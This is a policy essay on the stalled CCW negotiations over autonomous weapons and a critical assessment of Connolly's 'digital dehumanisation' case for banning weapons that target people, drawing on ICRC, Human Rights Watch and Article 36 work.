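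Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, described how closed-door talks weakened the text. The proposed "protocol" became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning on 21 November, diplomats were considering a text to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions. By half past three, both had been removed, and states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

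Drafting will therefore continue until 2028, and the expert group will recommend whether the text should be binding, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Nicole van Rooijen, the campaign's executive director, said the delay "puts civilians and humanity at risk".

Treaty supporters have a way around the veto. Under Article 8 of the CCW, any member can propose a new protocol, and if a majority agrees, the UN must convene a negotiating conference open to all states. In its August briefing, the campaign put that majority at 65. The 98 supporters may not provide it, because some may not be CCW members and others may favour a treaty but be unwilling to start negotiations over Russian and American objections. A protocol would not bind either country unless it chose to join.

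## What is Connolly's argument about digital dehumanisation, and how strong is it?

Connolly's 2024 article supported a ban on all autonomous weapons that target people, even those under meaningful human control. She had set out much of the moral case against such weapons in *Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanisation*, a short paper published by Stop Killer Robots in November 2022. She argued that these weapons reduce people to data and then kill them without anyone deciding that those particular people should die.

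There are good reasons to ban autonomous weapons that target people, but the best ones concern error and the law. It is harder to show that such a weapon would violate human dignity even if it never made a mistake. If the dignity argument is right, it also applies to weapons the ban would not cover.

### The definition and the scale of harms

Connolly defines digital dehumanisation as a process that turns people into data, which is then used to make decisions or take actions that "negatively affect their lives". In her account, this deprives people of dignity and removes or replaces human involvement and responsibility. She calls the resulting damage "automated harm".

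Her examples become steadily more serious. A grading algorithm can give students unfair marks, and a bank's software can refuse someone a mortgage. Welfare systems can wrongly deny benefits, and one of her sources reports that a Swedish algorithm stopped payments for up to 70,000 unemployed people. Facial recognition can put an innocent person in prison. Autonomous weapons are at the severe end because they can injure or kill.

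The definition is very broad. A speed camera that correctly catches a driver also turns a person into data, with unwelcome results for the driver, but few people would call it dehumanising. Connolly accepts that digitising information about people is not always a problem, but she doesn't say how to tell when it is, so readers can't use the label to decide whether a particular use is wrong.

Facial recognition, her closest comparison, also differs from most target profiles. Police use it to identify people, whereas a target profile based on heat or movement describes a type of target. A weapon using such a profile can attack people without identifying them, much as US forces did in signature strikes.

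### From sensor reading to strike

Connolly's paper describes autonomous weapons in the usual way, as weapons that apply force when their sensor readings match a target profile. Her account of these profiles draws partly on *Target profiles* (2019), which Richard Moyes wrote for the British non-profit Article 36. Moyes pointed out that a profile only approximates what the commander wants to hit, because it has to describe the target by what the sensors can measure.

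In an invented example, an army outpost expects raiders to come up a valley at night, so the commander activates an armed drone for six hours. Its target profile has four conditions: a heat source the size of an adult, an upright posture, movement towards the outpost at walking pace, and a straight object at least 80 centimetres long. Before dawn, a farmer walks up the valley to open an irrigation gate, with a spade on his shoulder. He meets all four conditions, and the drone kills him.

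The sensors measured the farmer correctly and nothing malfunctioned, but the profile didn't distinguish a spade from a rifle. A soldier with a night sight might have made the same mistake, or might have seen the man stop to clear weeds from a ditch, wondered whether a raider would do that, and waited.

Even an improved profile that matches 95% of raiders and only 2% of civilians might not be enough. If 10 raiders and 1,000 villagers use the valley while the drone is active, the profile will match about 10 raiders and 20 villagers, so about two thirds of the people the drone attacks will be civilians. With only 20 villagers, the expected number of civilian matches falls to 0.4. Commanders therefore need to know both how good the software is and who else is in the area. Moyes likewise argued that they must understand everything that could match a profile, including things they don't want to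 hit.

### The argument in five steps

Connolly did not number her premises, but her argument has roughly this structure:

1. The weapon processes a person as data.
2. No human decides that this person should die.
3. The weapon cannot understand context or doubt itself.
4. It becomes harder to work out who is responsible for an unlawful death.
5. The weapon therefore violates the person's dignity.

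Better technology won't stop an autonomous weapon from processing people as data, because sensors produce only data. A soldier's thermal sight also turns a person into data, but the soldier looks at the image and decides whether to fire, whereas an autonomous weapon can fire once the data match a target profile.

Connolly overstates her point when she writes that there is "no human involved in making this life or death decision". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, but its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) maintains that a human always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack. In the invented case, the commander chose to attack whoever matched the profile but made no decision about the farmer in particular. The narrower claim that no human makes a decision about the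 particular person attacked is true of every autonomous weapon by definition, and it is enough for Connolly's argument.

Her claim about context and doubt depends much more on the state of technology. Software can estimate how likely an identification is to be correct, and engineers can make a weapon hold fire when the estimate is too low. This could have saved the farmer, though it isn't doubt in the human sense. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) calls it implausible that machines could ever make the judgements that the right to life requires. AI has improved so quickly since Connolly wrote her paper that a permanent ban shouldn't depend on that prediction.

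The ICRC's legal version of the concern would be easier to defend. When commanders activate a weapon, they must judge whether every strike it might make would be lawful. But a person's legal status can change within seconds. If a raider in the valley puts down his rifle and raises his hands, the sensor readings could resemble those of a man about to shoulder a weapon. Even a white flag is ambiguous, because France and Belgium treat it as surrender while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to talk. Better software would recognise more surrenders, but the legal duty would still fall on a commander who had to make the judgement hours earlier.

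Responsibility depends on both technology and law. If nobody can explain why a machine-learning system chose a target, investigators will struggle to establish who was at fault. A government could formally solve this by making the commander liable for whatever the weapon hits. In a November 2019 policy note for Article 36, Maya Brehm objected that it is unfair to hold somebody responsible for a system they can't properly understand or control. But responsibility would be fairly clear in the case of the drone in the valley, because its profile had four simple conditions and the commander used it where people farm. Connolly's concern therefore applies more to opaque weapons than to crude ones.

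The remaining objection concerns dignity. Human Rights Watch maintains that it would be wrong for the drone to kill even an armed raider whom a soldier could lawfully have shot, because respect for dignity depends on how the decision is made as well as on who dies. On this view, only somebody who understands the value of a life may decide to end it. Connolly's conclusion depends on a principle like this, but her paper asserts that the weapons undermine dignity and doesn't defend such a principle.

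The principle is open to dispute, because an artillery crew may also kill a raider they have never seen or thought about as an individual. Moyes distinguished the two cases on the grounds that people choose the time and place of an artillery strike, while an autonomous weapon applies force to a type of thing wherever it appears. This is an important difference in control, but it doesn't clearly show that the gunners had more respect for the person they killed.

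### From the argument to a ban

Connolly's 2022 paper does not explicitly call for a ban. Her team did so in October 2023, in Automated Decision Research's *Targeting people and digital dehumanisation*, a two-page briefing with no named author. The team called for a two-tier treaty, including a ban on weapons that use sensors to target people directly, and noted that Austria and Palestine had proposed similar bans on targeting people. Connolly supported the same two-tier treaty in her 2024 article.

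Most of the argument is older than Connolly's paper. In 2013 Christof Heyns, then a UN investigator of unlawful killings, told the Human Rights Council that delegating lethal decisions to machines would dehumanise war further. Moyes wrote in 2019 that weapons which target people reduce them to "data points". In her note for Article 36, Brehm distinguished the danger of hitting the wrong people from the problem of "targeting people wrongly", which would remain even if every target were lawful, and she called for a ban.

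The ICRC (2021) then recommended that states rule out the use of autonomous weapons against human beings, warning of "death by algorithm". Connolly's paper connects these ideas with everyday automated decisions about grades, loans and benefits. The campaign had already begun to make that connection, and used the term "digital dehumanisation" in the title of a panel it held in June 2021 (Stop Killer Robots, *RightsCon*, 2021).

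A ban on targeting people would still let autonomous weapons kill them. Moyes made clear that he objected to profiles designed to identify people, not to every weapon that harms them. Under such a ban, an autonomous weapon could destroy a tank and kill its crew. The crew, like the raider, would die without anybody considering them as individuals. If that is what violates dignity, the ban is too narrow. The ICRC partly accepts this, saying that its ethical concerns cover all autonomous weapons that endanger people but are most acute when people are the targets.

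International humanitarian law gives a better reason to treat tanks and people differently. A tank is a military target by its nature, so its status rarely changes between a weapon's activation and its attack, but a soldier's status can change at any moment through surrender or an incapacitating wound.

The ban would also be easier to agree on before armies came to rely on such weapons. In 2021 the ICRC knew of no autonomous weapons in use against people except anti-personnel landmines. Some remotely controlled sentry guns already selected human targets, but a person still had to authorise the shot. Manufacturers had offered versions that did not need human authorisation.

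### Would soldiers do better?

Soldiers can dehumanise an enemy without software, and they sometimes kill civilians out of fear, anger or hatred. Human Rights Watch concedes that people violate human rights, "sometimes egregiously", but replies that they can also feel compassion and hold back, and can understand the consequences when they do wrong. This shows that soldiers can be merciful, but not that they are merciful often enough to be safer than a well-designed machine.

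A stronger reply is that autonomous weapons don't remove human cruelty from war. A commander who wanted to massacre a village could set a profile that matched everyone there, and would no longer need soldiers willing to shoot.

Supporters of autonomous weapons also argue that machines might follow the law better than people do. The ICRC replies that people use autonomous weapons too, so the proper comparison is between people who attack targets they have chosen and people who activate a weapon without knowing exactly what it will strike. It concludes that autonomous weapons always make it harder to anticipate and limit an attack's effects.

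"Always" is too strong here. An ordinary artillery shell can't turn away if a child runs into the target area after the crew has fired, whereas an autonomous weapon might recognise the child and abort. But an army could get much of this benefit without an autonomous weapon, by using the same recognition software to warn soldiers or block their shots while a person still decides whether to attack. The ICRC argues more generally that limits on autonomous weapons would not stop armies from using new technology to improve precision.

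Moyes, writing for Article 36, saw a danger in weapons that spare only the people they recognise as civilians. Civilians would have to prove their status to a machine, although the law presumes that a person is a civilian in cases of doubt.

Armies would still lose some military advantages under a ban. Those listed by the ICRC include faster attacks, larger swarms and the ability to keep fighting when an enemy jams communications. A drone that needs human approval can't attack once it loses contact with its operator. Whether that loss is acceptable depends partly on how often armies would need to attack individual people, rather than vehicles or missiles, in those conditions.

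### Aren't mines the same?

An anti-personnel mine also reacts to a sensor reading. In Moyes's example, the target profile is anything that presses on the mine with a weight of more than 10 kg, which includes small children and many animals. The mine has no computer and may contain only a spring, so digital dehumanisation can happen without digital technology.

Campaigners can accept this comparison, because most states have banned anti-personnel mines. Brehm and the ICRC use the 1997 treaty as a precedent for treating weapons that target people more strictly than weapons that target objects. But states banned the mines mainly because their effects are indiscriminate. The precedent therefore supports the argument about the farmer much better than the argument about the raider, whom the drone correctly identified.

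### What if a human approves the strike?

AI decision-support systems are harder to fit into Connolly's argument. Software that scores people as suspected militants, as Lavender reportedly did in Gaza, reduces them to data even if an officer approves every attack, so it fits her definition of digital dehumanisation. But her claim that no human decides does not apply when an officer gives that approval.

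Blanchard and Bruun (2025) argue in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that the practical difference is how an error leads to harm. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it attacks unless something stops it. If a decision-support system makes the same mistake, a person must believe it and act on it before anybody is hurt, but automation bias can turn that person into a "passive approver". Some equipment can work either way. The American Patriot missile system, for example, has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to fire, and an automatic mode, in which it engages targets itself.

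In the invented case, the army could replace the drone with software that alerts a soldier to a "probable armed raider". With five minutes of video, the soldier could watch the farmer clear the ditch. But human approval would do almost nothing to protect the farmer if the soldier had only the alert and ten seconds to decide, because the soldier would have less information than the drone had.

Human Rights Watch warns in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) that such users judge what is lawful from an account of events that may be wrong and that they cannot check. It joined Stop Killer Robots in calling for an immediate moratorium on basing targeting decisions on any AI system. The moratorium would last until states put safeguards in place, including limits on speed and scale that keep the systems within their users' mental capacity.

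Article 36's *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* extends the moral objection to these systems, which the organisation says risk "treating people en masse as objects to be processed". Article 36 wants states to stop using AI "as a basis" for recommending targets for now, and to adopt rules that prevent AI from being the "primary basis" for life-and-death decisions. The second standard is looser and could allow an army to use software to find possible targets, provided analysts then checked the evidence independently.

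Some governments say that military AI could protect civilians. Blanchard and Bruun mention proposals to use it to map critical infrastructure and better estimate the damage an attack would cause. Article 36 replies that the pattern so far has been more attacks with little human evaluation. That is a good reason to restrict software that nominates people for attack, but a much weaker reason to restrict software used to identify hospitals near a target.
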